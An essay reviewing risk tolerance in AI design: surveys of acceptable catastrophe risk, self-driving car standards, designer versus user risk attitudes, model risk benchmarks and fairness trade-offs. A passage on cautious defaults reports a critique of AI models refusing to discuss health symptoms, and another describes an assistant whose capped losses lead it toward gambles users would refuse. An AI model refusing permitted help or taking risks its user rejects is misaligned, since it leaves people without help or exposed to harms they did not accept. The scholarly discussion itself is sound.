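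A larger exercise, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also measured expected harm. Over three rounds, 272 experts rated the severity of 24 risks and judged who was vulnerable to them and who was responsible. Peter Slattery of MIT FutureTech told UQ News (2026) that the public and users bear most of the harm but have limited power to reduce it. If he is right, the experts' own risk tolerance would matter less than that of the people they consider most exposed.

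Developers' behaviour is an unreliable guide to how much risk they tolerate. Noetel puts AI researchers' and company chief executives' estimates of catastrophic risk at between 2% and 25%. A chief executive who estimates 25% and keeps building AI seems to accept a 25% risk, but may be counting only the marginal risk that their own company adds, or may even believe that the company reduces the total risk by being more careful. Starr made the same inference from accident statistics, with a similar weakness. To learn what developers tolerate, somebody would have to ask them what probability of catastrophe would make them stop, and whether their answer would change if their competitors stopped too.

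Economists have calculated a tolerable risk without surveying anyone. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who must decide whether to allow AI that would raise economic growth to 30% a year but might cause immediate extinction. The risk the planner would accept depends on how risk-averse the economists assume the planner is. In one case, the limit is 0.0028%, but with lower risk aversion it is far higher.

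Surveys of the public in other countries have mostly measured concern about AI or support for it. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) compared American voters' and AI experts' answers to the same questions. The voters considered the risks more likely and more serious than the experts did, and were keener to slow AI down. Beliefs about danger probably explain only part of such differences. In *Support for AI Development* (2024), people rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Each additional point was associated with about 0.2 points more agreement that AI development should continue, so two people could expect the same harm from AI and still disagree about building it.

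### How safe must a self-driving car be?

Self-driving cars are easier to ask about because the alternative is a human driver, whose risks are familiar and well measured. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China. Each person said whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from one kind of vehicle, either self-driving or human-driven. The researchers then compared the risk levels that equal shares of people accepted for each kind.

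Liu and colleagues found that people tolerated self-driving vehicles only if they were four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, which means preventing 75% to 80% of the harm. Half of the respondents wanted the risk to be about one hundredth of the current traffic risk. The researchers call the first standard "tolerable" and the second "broadly acceptable", terms the British safety regulator also uses. Both standards are stricter for machines than for people, but the fourfold to fivefold gap is much smaller than the factor of 1,000 that Starr thought he had found between voluntary and involuntary risks.

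Later work supports the general result. Liu, Wang and Vincent concluded in *Self-Driving Vehicles Against Human Drivers* (2020) that being as safe as human drivers was "far from enough". Nees (2019) found that most drivers in a US online sample considered themselves safer than average. Most also wanted a self-driving car to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would ride in it, buy it or allow it on public roads.

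Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, use the same belief to explain why American respondents demand extreme levels of safety. Someone who thinks they drive better than average will see a car that is slightly safer than average as a step down. Shariff and colleagues also point to algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust a machine's judgment less than a person's even when the machine performs better.

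Drivers who think they are safer than average aren't always wrong. Suppose 10 reckless drivers out of 100 cause half of all crashes. Each of the other 90 then has only 56% of the average crash rate. A self-driving car with 60% of the average rate would be slightly less safe than those 90 drivers. Crashes would fall by 40% if all 100 drivers switched to the car, but would rise by 4% if only the 90 careful drivers did. So a careful driver could reasonably refuse the car and still want the law to make reckless drivers use one.

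High safety standards can also lead to more deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) compared introducing self-driving cars when they were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early introduction saved more lives in most scenarios, partly because the cars could improve while in use. Respondents who ask for a fivefold improvement may not have considered how many people would die in the meantime.

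### Values or mistakes?

Paul Slovic, who worked on the 1978 survey of acceptable risk, wrote in *Perception of Risk* (1987) that public attitudes contain wisdom as well as error. He argued that laypeople have a richer idea of risk than experts do, because they also consider whether a hazard is voluntary and whether it threatens future generations. Shrader-Frechette went further in *Risk and Rationality* (1991), arguing that experts also make biased guesses when data are scarce, and that a low probability of harm doesn't give anyone the right to impose the risk without consent.

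The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who later ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, argues in *Risk and Reason* (2002) that many public fears are mistaken. People judge a hazard by how easily they can picture it, and once they are afraid they may ignore how unlikely it is. He cites an experiment in which people would typically pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of an electric shock, but only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. He wants regulators to rely on expert estimates and compare costs with benefits.

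Sunstein accepts that a democracy may give extra weight to an unfair or uncontrollable risk, but he doubts that people always have fairness or control in mind when they call a risk unacceptable. Passengers choose to fly, for example, yet many people classify the risk of a plane crash as involuntary. He thinks people who call a risk "involuntary" often just mean that it is expensive to avoid.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues replied in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) that people's fears often express their view of a good society, so a regulator who treats those fears as errors may discard the values behind them. Sunstein answered in *Misfearing* (2006) that a government should respond to people's values but not to their factual mistakes. That distinction is hard to dispute in principle, and the two sides disagree largely about how often a regulator can separate values from factual mistakes.

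Some of the survey evidence supports Sunstein's view. At most half of drivers can be safer than the median driver, even if most believe they are. The Queensland respondents who wanted airline-level safety but didn't refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe may not have had a clear idea of either level of risk, and the shock experiment gives a reason to suspect this.

But the Queensland researchers stated the 1% in the question, so people who refused it weren't overestimating the probability, although some may have reacted to "catastrophic" and ignored the number. Refusing a small chance of an enormous loss, even for large benefits, is a coherent position. Slovic's view also fits earlier research, summarised in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), in which the public prioritises ethical and social implications while experts focus on scientific and technical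 risks. The public isn't always the more fearful group, though. Health experts worry more than the public about smoking and obesity, according to the same paper.

In Sunstein's typical examples, the public thinks a hazard is more dangerous than experts do, so following the experts would loosen regulation. For AI, replacing the public's estimate of the danger with the experts' would not close the gap Noetel finds, because his comparison already uses expert estimates. A follower of Sunstein could still argue that AI's benefits justify a higher limit than aviation's, but that is an argument about values, on which AI experts have no special authority.

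A regulator would also have to choose which experts to follow. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. In a newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if AI progresses rapidly by 2030. The experts attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI in that case, but about 30% if progress is slow.

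### Wording, small numbers and consent

The options in a survey can change even which side the public seems to favour. In early 2026, the Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* found that 46% of 2,010 Australians thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, reports 64% for nearly the same question. Almost everyone in the Lowy poll took a side, while the campaign presumably offered a middle answer. The campaign's respondents also preferred "balanced" regulation when they could choose it, but 69% chose strict rules when that option was removed.

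Vague questions cause a similar problem. Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025) reports that a quarter of Australians said AI presents a risk of human extinction within 20 years. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% could honestly answer yes or no.

Asking for a number doesn't necessarily help. The American survey of voters and experts measured the likelihood of extinction with a slider that started at 0% and moved in steps of 1%. A person who thought the chance was 0.1% had to report either 0% or 1%, which is ten times too high. The slider also couldn't express a limit as low as 0.0014%, the aviation-level figure calculated above. Researchers could offer finer scales or describe risks as "1 in 70,000", but few people have experience with such small probabilities.

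On some questions, people may have no settled opinion to measure. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI systems by their failure rates, notes that society has no agreed failure rate for emergency response or urgent medical triage, where people have so far relied on instinct. The paper argues that engineers can't set the rate alone and that public deliberation must first create a consensus. Survey respondents who have had a few minutes to think about an unfamiliar risk may well change their minds after such deliberation.

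Answering a survey also isn't consent. The Queensland respondents knew their answers would neither expose them to a catastrophe nor give them 20 more years of life. They didn't have to bear the consequences of a delay, and they couldn't negotiate the terms or withdraw later. Passengers in a self-driving taxi at least choose the ride, although pedestrians crossing in front of it don't. With advanced AI, nobody can choose the risk for themselves alone. If half the population would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe for longer lives, they can only take that chance by imposing it on the other half and on everyone outside Australia, whom the researchers never asked.

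## Whose attitude to risk should a designer build into a system?

A risk limit rules out some of a system's options, but the system still has to choose among the rest. Its choice depends partly on its risk attitude, which is how heavily it weighs bad outcomes against good ones when it knows the probabilities. Some people would give up a small certain gain for a 50% chance of a large one, and others wouldn't, so a designer has to decide whose attitude the system should have.

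The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, connects this decision to what she calls the moral proxy problem. A machine with no moral responsibility of its own acts as a proxy for people, but it is often unclear which people. It may stand in for an individual user, for the driver or nurse whose decisions it now makes, or for the designer or regulator who decides how thousands of machines behave.

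One of Thoma's examples is an automated rescue centre that can send a team to only one of two accidents. At the smaller accident, the team will certainly save one person. At the larger one, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Going to the larger accident saves 1.5 lives on average, so a machine that maximises the expected number of lives saved will always send the team there. Thoma thinks that many human coordinators would choose the certain rescue, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

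A designer might have to settle 100 such choices in advance with a single rule. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average. Thoma puts the chance that gambling saves fewer than 100 at under 0.5%, and concludes that a designer who still refused to gamble would be unreasonably cautious. The coordinator and the designer can therefore have good reasons to want different behaviour from the same machine.

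The number of repetitions needed depends on how much better the gamble is on average. Thoma also considers a version where the chance of saving the three is only 34%. The gamble then saves 1.02 people on average, barely more than one. By my calculation, always gambling over 100 rescues would save fewer than 100 people about 46% of the time. It would take about 33,000 rescues to bring that chance down to 0.5%, and a rescue service may never face so many.

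### One choice or a thousand

The same attitude to risk can lead to opposite choices. In an invented example, a safe act yields 4 units of some good, and a risky act yields 10 or 0 with equal chance. The user values every unit equally, so a refusal of the risky act can't be due to the tenth unit mattering less than the first.

Standard expected utility theory multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. This makes the risky act worth 5, so it beats the safe one. Lara Buchak's alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, from her book *Risk and Rationality* (2013), lets a person give less weight to the better outcomes. For a bet with two outcomes, the formula is:

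`value = worse outcome + r(p) × (better outcome − worse outcome)`

Here p is the probability of the better outcome, and the function r describes the person's attitude to risk. For a risk-neutral person, r(p) = p. A cautious person might have r(p) = p², which turns a probability of 0.5 into a weight of 0.25. The risky act is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 to this person, so they take the safe 4.

Over 1,000 independent choices, the risky policy yields about 5,000 units in total, with a standard deviation of about 158, while the safe policy yields 4,000. The chance that the risky policy does worse is about 1 in 10 billion. If someone applies the same p² weighting to the total, they value the risky policy at about 4,911 and so prefer it. Eight independent choices are enough to reverse the preference.

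| Choices considered together | Value of the risky policy per choice | Better policy with p² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | safe |
| 7, independent | 3.95 | safe |
| 8, independent | 4.02 | risky |
| 1,000, independent | 4.91 | risky |
| 1,000, in five blocks of 200 that succeed or fail together | 3.77 | safe |
| 1,000 that all succeed or fail together | 2.50 | safe |

The last two rows matter for AI because copies of one model are not independent. If all 1,000 copies succeed or fail together, the designer is making one large bet, and the argument for refusing it applies again. Using five different models, with 200 copies of each, doesn't spread the risk enough to change this.

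Even a modest chance of a shared fault can change which policy a designer prefers. Suppose the choices are independent except that one fault could reduce every result to zero. A risk-neutral designer would prefer the risky policy if the chance of that fault was below 20%, while a designer with the p² attitude would prefer it only if the chance was below about 10%. Thoma assumes independence in her examples, so her argument for risk neutrality is strongest for frequent, separate accidents and weakest for a disaster that could affect every copy at once.

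The total also doesn't show how the winnings are distributed. If 1,000 users each take the risky act once, about 500 of them end up with nothing. They could pool their winnings so that each gets about 5 units, and even the cautious users should agree to that. But people can't pool their chances of survival in the same way. Thoma points out that a risk-neutral design doesn't change any user's outcomes or probabilities, so a cautious user has no reason of their own to endorse it.

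### Thoma's two answers and their costs

Thoma gives two main arguments for designing a machine from the user's perspective. First, if the law holds users responsible for what their machines do, it seems unfair to make them answer for a choice that makes sense only across thousands of machines. Second, since reasonable people differ about risk, a government or company should perhaps let them choose, for instance with an adjustable risk setting.

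On the other hand, designers decide thousands of cases at once. To copy each user's caution, they would have to ignore extra deaths they could predict. Thoma also draws on Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), which argues that luck largely determines which owner's car ends up in a fatal situation. This is a reason to hold a larger group or the manufacturer responsible, and whoever is responsible has some claim to have the decision framed from their perspective.

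Sometimes the users' and designer's perspectives agree. For example, every driver may prefer a common driving style that prevents traffic jams. But when the risks are independent, coordination brings no such benefit, and Thoma argues that the designer has to choose one perspective. Overall results will almost certainly be worse if the designer chooses the users' perspective. Choosing the designer's perspective gives companies or governments control over decisions that individuals used to make, and some of the machine's choices will go against considered human judgement.

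Thoma observes that the usual way of building artificial agents already favours the designer's perspective, with little debate. Engineers define a score for how well the agent achieves its goals, then build it to maximise the expected score, which makes it risk-neutral about that score.

### Copying the user or offering a menu

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), which OpenAI funded, applies the problem to AI agents that book flights or invest money for a user. It contrasts "proxy agents", which copy their users' risk attitudes, with "off-the-shelf tools", whose risk attitudes developers set or constrain. Several compromises lie between these, such as an agent that copies its user's attitude except where the user is reckless.

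Designers have good reason to make an agent that writes emails in somebody's name behave as that person would. For most other uses, Clatterbuck and colleagues favour tools that don't copy the user's attitude to risk. Some users would choose agents that put them or other people in danger, and human professionals don't normally copy their clients' attitudes either. For example, a doctor needn't order every possible test because a patient is anxious.

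Their model is the menu of portfolios that American employees choose from when they save for retirement. In one example, with hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014, a conservative portfolio grew by 8.1% a year and lost at most 14%, while an aggressive one grew by 10% a year but at one point lost 44.4%. Savers see the figures before they choose, and experts leave out extremes such as a portfolio made up entirely of shares.

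A developer still needs to find out which of the available attitudes to risk suits a user. Economists often show people a list of paired lotteries, one safer and one riskier, and record where they switch from one to the other. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise against relying on this method. People take more risks with imaginary money than with real money, and different lottery methods can disagree about which people are more cautious.

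One proposal is to start by asking users how willing they are to take risks, on a scale from 0 to 10. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, this question gave a fairly reliable estimate of people's general attitude to risk. A developer would sort the answers into five classes and match each to a type of behaviour. For an international flight, a travel agent program might get someone who answered 0 or 1 to the airport six hours early, someone who answered 4 to 6 three hours early, and someone who answered 9 or 10 one hour early. The program would then adjust to the user's feedback, but only for travel, because a person who takes risks with flight times may be careful with a pension.

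The method is crude, but asking people for more detail also has problems. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), which compares written instructions with records of past choices as ways to guide an agent, warns that people can't fully put their preferences into words. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* (2025) objects on privacy grounds to giving AI providers details of people's mental health, criminal history and finances to tailor an agent's caution.

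Copying an attitude to risk correctly may not be enough. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) describes an assistant whose losses end when a dissatisfied user stops talking to it. The user may go on suffering from its bad advice long afterwards. Because the assistant's losses are capped, it can favour a gamble that the user would refuse. A heavier penalty for the worst outcome has no effect once the cap applies. A company has a similar incentive if a disaster would cost the public more than the company is worth.

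Agents may also change how much risk users want them to take. Clatterbuck and colleagues mention a coin toss that pays $1,000 on heads and costs $750 on tails. Many people would refuse one toss but accept 100, which earn $12,500 on average and lose money only about 7% of the time. Someone whose agent makes the same kind of small decision hundreds of times therefore has a reason to want it close to risk-neutral. The conflict with the designer then mostly disappears, though it remains for rare, serious decisions.

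### What current models do by default

If a developer doesn't choose a risk attitude, training will still produce some pattern of risky or cautious choices. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the 2024 work, measured this pattern. In one test, a model chose between an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The researchers looked for the amount at which it switched to the guaranteed option.

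Among OpenAI's full-size models, the switching point rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, a value the researchers count as risk-neutral. They suspect that newer models calculate the average and choose the larger number, which would also explain why the answers have become less sensitive to wording.

Mikaelson and colleagues also varied who would receive the tokens. Five of nine models distinguished between recipients, and those five were at least as cautious for a human as for anyone else. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 switched at 7.98 tokens for a human and 9.10 for itself. GPT-5.6 Sol switched at 9.50 for every recipient. So a user who gives GPT-5.6 Sol such a decision gets the risk-neutral behaviour that Thoma associates with the designer's perspective, even though the model is supposedly choosing for one person.

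Claude Opus 5 was the exception among the newest models profiled in detail, as it was strongly risk-averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios. In one sample answer about a teachers' pension fund, it gave up a higher average return partly because the teachers hadn't agreed to the risk. Its choices also varied more with the wording of the question, which makes them harder to predict.

Tests with small stakes may mislead us about any of these models. Claude Opus 5 gave up about 5% of a bet's average value for certainty when that value was $10, but about 15% when it was $10 million. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) reports that at least some models have more stable risk attitudes across navigation, medical triage and investment tasks. Mikaelson and colleagues tested only bets with even odds, but a safety engineer would mostly want to know how a model treats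 a very small chance of disaster.

### People who are neither user nor designer

In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. As Clatterbuck and colleagues recount, Uber's software delayed hard braking by one second, partly to avoid false alarms. The delay put people on the road at some risk. Uber had also disabled another automatic braking system that investigators thought would probably have prevented the crash. Prosecutors charged only the test driver. The pedestrian was neither a user nor a designer, and nobody had asked people like her how to balance false alarms against late braking.

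Another of Thoma's cases has the same feature. A self-driving car approaches someone stumbling at the roadside. If it stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing that person. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills two people in another car. Its passenger is safe either way. Changing lanes causes fewer deaths on average (0.002 against 0.003), but a cautious owner might want the car to stay in its lane to rule out two deaths. Over 100,000 such situations, that caution would lead to about 100 more deaths, none of them the owner's, so it's hard to see why the owner's attitude to risk should decide what the car does.

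Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) starts from the presumption that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. An absolute right would make ordinary life impossible, since even careful driving endangers somebody. Hansson therefore allows people to exchange risks, so you may endanger me slightly by driving if I may do the same to you. A person's exposure must be "part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage", as Clatterbuck and colleagues quote him.

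This test has two conditions, fairness and benefit to the person exposed. In the hypothetical power grid, a patient on a ventilator would have a strong objection to a controller that only lowers bills, because she bears far more risk than her neighbours for the same small saving.

It is hard to decide how much to include in the "system". A developer could argue that the person at risk benefits from electricity, modern medicine and AI research in general, and that one extra risk is part of that bargain. Almost any risk would pass under such a broad definition. But if each project had to benefit every person it endangered, one person who lost slightly could block a power line that would protect thousands. Hansson's test is a good guide to what a designer should investigate, but it doesn't produce a risk limit until somebody has decided what the system includes.

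*Ethical risk for AI* (2025) argues that people are at "ethical risk" if they depend on somebody else's decisions about an AI system and that person could harm or wrong them by neglecting a responsibility. The patient could be in this position even if her current risk is low, because the grid company might loosen the limit next year without asking her.

### Before or after the outcome

T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) offers another way to decide whether one person may endanger another. Under his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any set of principles that allowed it. Contractualists compare individual complaints and don't let many small benefits add up to outweigh one person's severe loss. They disagree about what counts as a complaint when the loss is only a possibility.

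The ex ante approach judges each person's prospects before the outcome, so someone who faces a one-in-a-million chance of death has a very small complaint. The ex post approach considers how people actually end up, so whoever dies has a full complaint for the loss of their life. In 1998, Scanlon rejected shrinking a complaint in proportion to the probability of the harm. He thought probability mattered because it affects how much care we can demand of each other.

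Johann Frick defends the ex ante approach in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In his main example, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves every child but leaves each with a paralysed leg. A second gives each child a 99.9% chance of complete health and a 0.1% chance of death, so about 1,000 children will probably die. The ex post approach favours the first vaccine, because death is worse than a paralysed leg. But every parent thinking only of their own child could reasonably choose the second, and Frick thinks the government may choose it too.

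These approaches roughly match the two ways of writing the power grid rule. The per-person rule suits an ex ante contractualist, while the group rule is closer to the ex post concern. An engineer who chooses between the two rules therefore takes a side in this dispute, probably without knowing it exists.

Ex post contractualism has trouble permitting ordinary activities such as flying. If millions of people fly, somebody will almost certainly die, and that death is worse than the inconvenience a ban would cause any one passenger. Scanlon can reply that a ban would demand too much care, but then he has to say how much care is enough, which is hard to do without considering how unlikely the deaths are.

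Ex ante contractualism seems to allow too much. Suppose a government picks a few people by lottery and kills them in medical experiments that save many more lives. Before the draw, this policy raises everyone's chance of survival. Frick replies that we must also judge each stage of a policy separately. After the draw, the government could not justify the killing to any of the people it picked.

The riskier vaccine passes this test because nobody later acts against a child known to be vulnerable. The grid controller may not pass as easily, because its designer approves a rule without knowing which patients it will affect, but the controller later cuts power to a particular district whose patients are on its register.

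Better data can also change the ex ante judgement. Each of the 20,000 patients may seem to face a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. A more detailed world model might show that 200 of them, at the end of an unreliable line, each face a risk of 1 in 100, while the rest face almost none. The expected number of power losses is still two a year, but those 200 now have a much stronger complaint, so a company that relies on the average would have a reason not to collect more detailed data.

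### Choosing cautiously for other people

Designers rarely know the attitudes to risk of everyone their system might endanger. For such cases, Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, proposes assuming the most cautious attitude within reason unless you know that the person has a different one. Clatterbuck and colleagues quote an example she gave later. A driver who finds broken seatbelts should ask the passengers before driving without fixing them, but needn't ask before fixing them and arriving late, even if everyone would have preferred to skip the repair.

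Buchak applies the principle to fairness in general. She imagines people choosing how to distribute benefits without knowing which position in society they will occupy, a thought experiment that goes back to John Harsanyi and John Rawls. If they choose cautiously, they give extra weight to the worst positions. She concludes that everyone's interests matter, but the interests of worse-off people matter more.

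Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that the seatbelt example counts the harm of exposing people to a loss but ignores the harm of depriving them of a gain. In the earlier choice between 4 units and a gamble on 10 or 0, a cautious default gives each person one unit less on average, and those who would have taken the gamble can fairly complain. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that treating losses as more important already assumes a strong aversion to risk. *The Pitfalls of Over-Alignment* similarly argues that overly cautious answers from AI models to health questions are unethical and dangerous. Refusing to discuss a symptom, for example, may protect the developer but leave the patient without useful advice.

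Other critics object to the method itself. *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) argues that Buchak's approach leads to choices that go against what every rational individual involved would prefer. A simplified version of the rescue case, using a plain count of lives instead of her full method, shows how caution can do this. Suppose there is one victim at the smaller accident and three at the larger, and none of the four knows which accident they will be in. Each has a 25% chance of survival if the team goes to the smaller accident and a 37.5% chance if it goes to the larger one. All four should prefer the larger chance, however cautious they are. But a coordinator with the p² attitude values the gamble at only 0.75 lives and so chooses the certain rescue of one person. The coordinator is cautious about the number of people saved, which is different from respecting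 the victims' caution about their own lives.

In *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*, Weithman (2025) objects that Buchak and Harsanyi share an untenable assumption, that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. If he is right, Buchak's general theory of fairness loses its main support. A designer could still adopt the cautious default for the narrower reason that the people at risk haven't agreed to the gamble and it may be impossible to compensate them if it goes wrong. This reason is weaker when the cautious choice is also dangerous, as it is for the patient who gets no advice.

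Someone also has to decide which attitudes to risk count as "within reason". Half of the Queensland respondents would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even for enormous benefits. If that attitude is reasonable, then under Buchak's principle a developer should follow it when choosing for strangers, including the many who would accept the risk. A developer who calls it unreasonable needs to justify that judgment, which serves the developer's financial interests.

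## What can a specification do when people disagree about what counts as harm?

Changing the risk threshold doesn't settle disagreements about which outcomes are harms. People who differ only in their attitude to risk agree on which outcome is bad. A cautious patient and a bold one, for example, may accept different chances of losing power, but both consider it a harm.

Suppose the invented grid company wants to protect people who depend on medical equipment but aren't on its register. Household meters can report electricity use every minute, and software could recognise the pattern of a ventilator. Some residents doubt that the software works, which is a factual disagreement that a trial could settle. Others believe it works but think it would miss too many ventilators, which is a disagreement about risk tolerance. Still others object to a company knowing when they sleep, cook and leave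 home, even if nobody leaks or misuses the data, while their neighbours see no harm in the company knowing this.

The privacy objection doesn't fit the rule `P<=ε [ F<=T H ]`, because whoever defines `H` decides the dispute before anyone chooses ε. If `H` includes the monitoring itself, the probability of harm is 100%, so any ε below that forbids the plan. If `H` leaves monitoring out, the rule doesn't limit it.

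### Values without a common scale

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1969) wrote that where people agree on ends, only technical questions about means remain. But he thought that people's ends do conflict, and that we must weigh a person's liberty against equality, justice, happiness, security and public order. Value pluralism is the view that there are several real values which cannot all be reduced to one scale. If it is right, the residents who care most about privacy and those who care most about patients may both be right about what matters.

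Philosophers call values incommensurable if they lack a common measure, but they use the term in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the idea to Greek geometry. The diagonal of a square is longer than its side, but no ratio of whole numbers gives exactly how much longer. Some philosophers use "incommensurable" in this sense, for values that people can rank but not measure on one numerical scale. Others use it only for values that people can't rank either.

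In *The possibility of parity*, Ruth Chang (2002) argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such options "on a par". For example, someone may be unable to rank a career in accounting against one in skydiving. A small pay rise improves the accounting career but may not make it better than skydiving, as it would if the two careers had been equally good.

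A formula with weights can't represent someone who stays undecided about a plan when its benefits increase slightly, although there is nothing odd about that attitude. Say the meter plan would monitor 500,000 homes and prevent five power losses a year among unregistered patients. A weighted formula treats one power loss as being as bad as monitoring w homes, so the plan goes ahead if 5w is more than 500,000. The formula can represent a resident as undecided only if w is exactly 100,000. If she would still be undecided when the plan prevented six power losses, w would have to be about 83,000, so no single w describes her.

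*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects that most methods for training AI on human choices assume a single score can represent a person's preferences. One alternative it lists is a range of values. If w could be anything from 20,000 to 500,000, software would recommend the meter plan only if the plan passed at every value in the range. The plan passes at 500,000 and fails at 20,000, so the software would have to report that it can't decide. Someone would still have to choose the ends of the range.

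In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), Chang says that forcing a ranking on options that are on a par distorts values. She wants AI systems to recognise hard choices and present them to people. Kangyu Wang's *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that agents built on multi-objective optimisation, a standard way of pursuing several goals at once, can't tell when options are incommensurable. These methods typically list the options where improving on one goal means doing worse on another, but that list mixes hard choices with easy ones, such as monitoring one more home to save a thousand patients. Wang adds that putting a human in the loop isn't enough in many settings. A grid controller may have only seconds to act, so people would have to make its hard choices in advance, when they write the specification.

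### Two definitions of fairness that conflict

Sometimes mathematicians can prove that two reasonable demands conflict. The best-known case concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores how likely American criminal defendants are to reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) recounts that journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant the same for both groups, because about the same share of those who received it in each group went on to reoffend. Both findings were correct, but the two sides disagreed about which kind of inequality makes a tool unfair.

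An invented example shows why the tool could not satisfy both. Two groups have 600 people each. In Group A, 300 people reoffend (50%), and in Group B, 240 do (40%). These base rates are close to those in the data Chouldechova used, which were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

| | High risk, reoffended | High risk, did not | Low risk, reoffended | Low risk, did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
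| Group A | 240 | 60 | 60 | 240 |
| Group B, if ratings mean the same as in A | 160 | 40 | 80 | 320 |
| Group B, if error rates are the same as in A | 192 | 72 | 48 | 288 |

Suppose a rating means the same in both groups, so that 80% of people rated high-risk reoffend (240 of 300 in Group A and 160 of 200 in Group B), as do 20% of those rated low-risk. Among people who never reoffend, the tool wrongly rates 20% of Group A as high-risk (60 of 300), compared with 11% of Group B (40 of 360). Among people who do reoffend, it wrongly rates 20% of Group A and 33% of Group B as low-risk.

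In the last row, Group B has the same error rates as Group A, 20% for both kinds of mistake. Of the people rated high-risk in Group B, 73% reoffend (192 of 264), compared with 80% in Group A. A judge who knows this has a reason to treat the same rating differently depending on the defendant's group.

Chouldechova explains the conflict with an equation:

`FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)`

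Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, and PPV is the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct. FPR is the share of non-reoffenders who get a high-risk rating, and FNR is the share of reoffenders the tool misses. If PPV is the same in both groups and below 100%, but p differs, the groups can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for scores that give a probability in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They set three conditions. A score of 70% must mean a 70% chance of reoffending in each group, people who reoffend must have the same average score in both groups, and people who don't reoffend must also have the same average score in both groups. A tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. It can nearly meet them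 only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the rates are nearly equal. The result applies to human judges as well as to software.

Which mistake does the most harm depends on how the rating is used. Chouldechova considers a simple sentencing policy that gives people rated high-risk a longer sentence. If a high-risk rating adds 10 months in the invented example, people in Group A who would never reoffend serve 2 extra months on average, and those in Group B serve 1.1. But some ratings are used to offer high-risk people support in staying out of trouble. In that case the more harmful mistake is missing someone who needs support, which happens more often in Group B. Either group could therefore use the same counts to support a complaint.

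An engineer could write both definitions of fairness into a specification, and a verifier could then prove that no realistic tool meets it. The proof would stop a developer from promising both, but the engineer would still have to drop one requirement or loosen them. Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly avoid recommending how to resolve the conflict.

### Can mathematics settle what "safe" means?

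Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematics alone can't remove the vagueness in the word "safe". They compare it to the puzzle of how many grains of sand make a heap. Some philosophers think there is an exact number that nobody knows, and Dobbe and colleagues see the same attitude in engineers who study people's behaviour to discover their true preferences. Other philosophers think no exact boundary exists in the world. People who think this way about values tend to reject a system outright, because any formula would leave out somebody's values. Still others think a heap is whatever a community agrees to call one, and the equivalent in AI is to adopt agreed measures, such as tests for bias.

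Dobbe and colleagues consider all these responses incomplete. They take Chang's idea of parity, which she developed for one person's choices, and extend it to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power, which makes a hard choice political. They want people to be able to object when developers decide what a system is for, what its model represents, how to test it and how to run it. Once the system is in use, people should be able to leave it ("exit") or get it changed ("voice"). Residents can hardly leave a power grid, so voice matters more for them. If people still disagree, Dobbe and colleagues want to preserve the option of not building the system.

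That last option protects people from having a system imposed on them, but it isn't neutral, because unregistered patients will keep losing power if nobody builds the meter software. Dobbe and colleagues also ask participants to agree on how to make decisions, and people who disagree about harm may disagree about that too.

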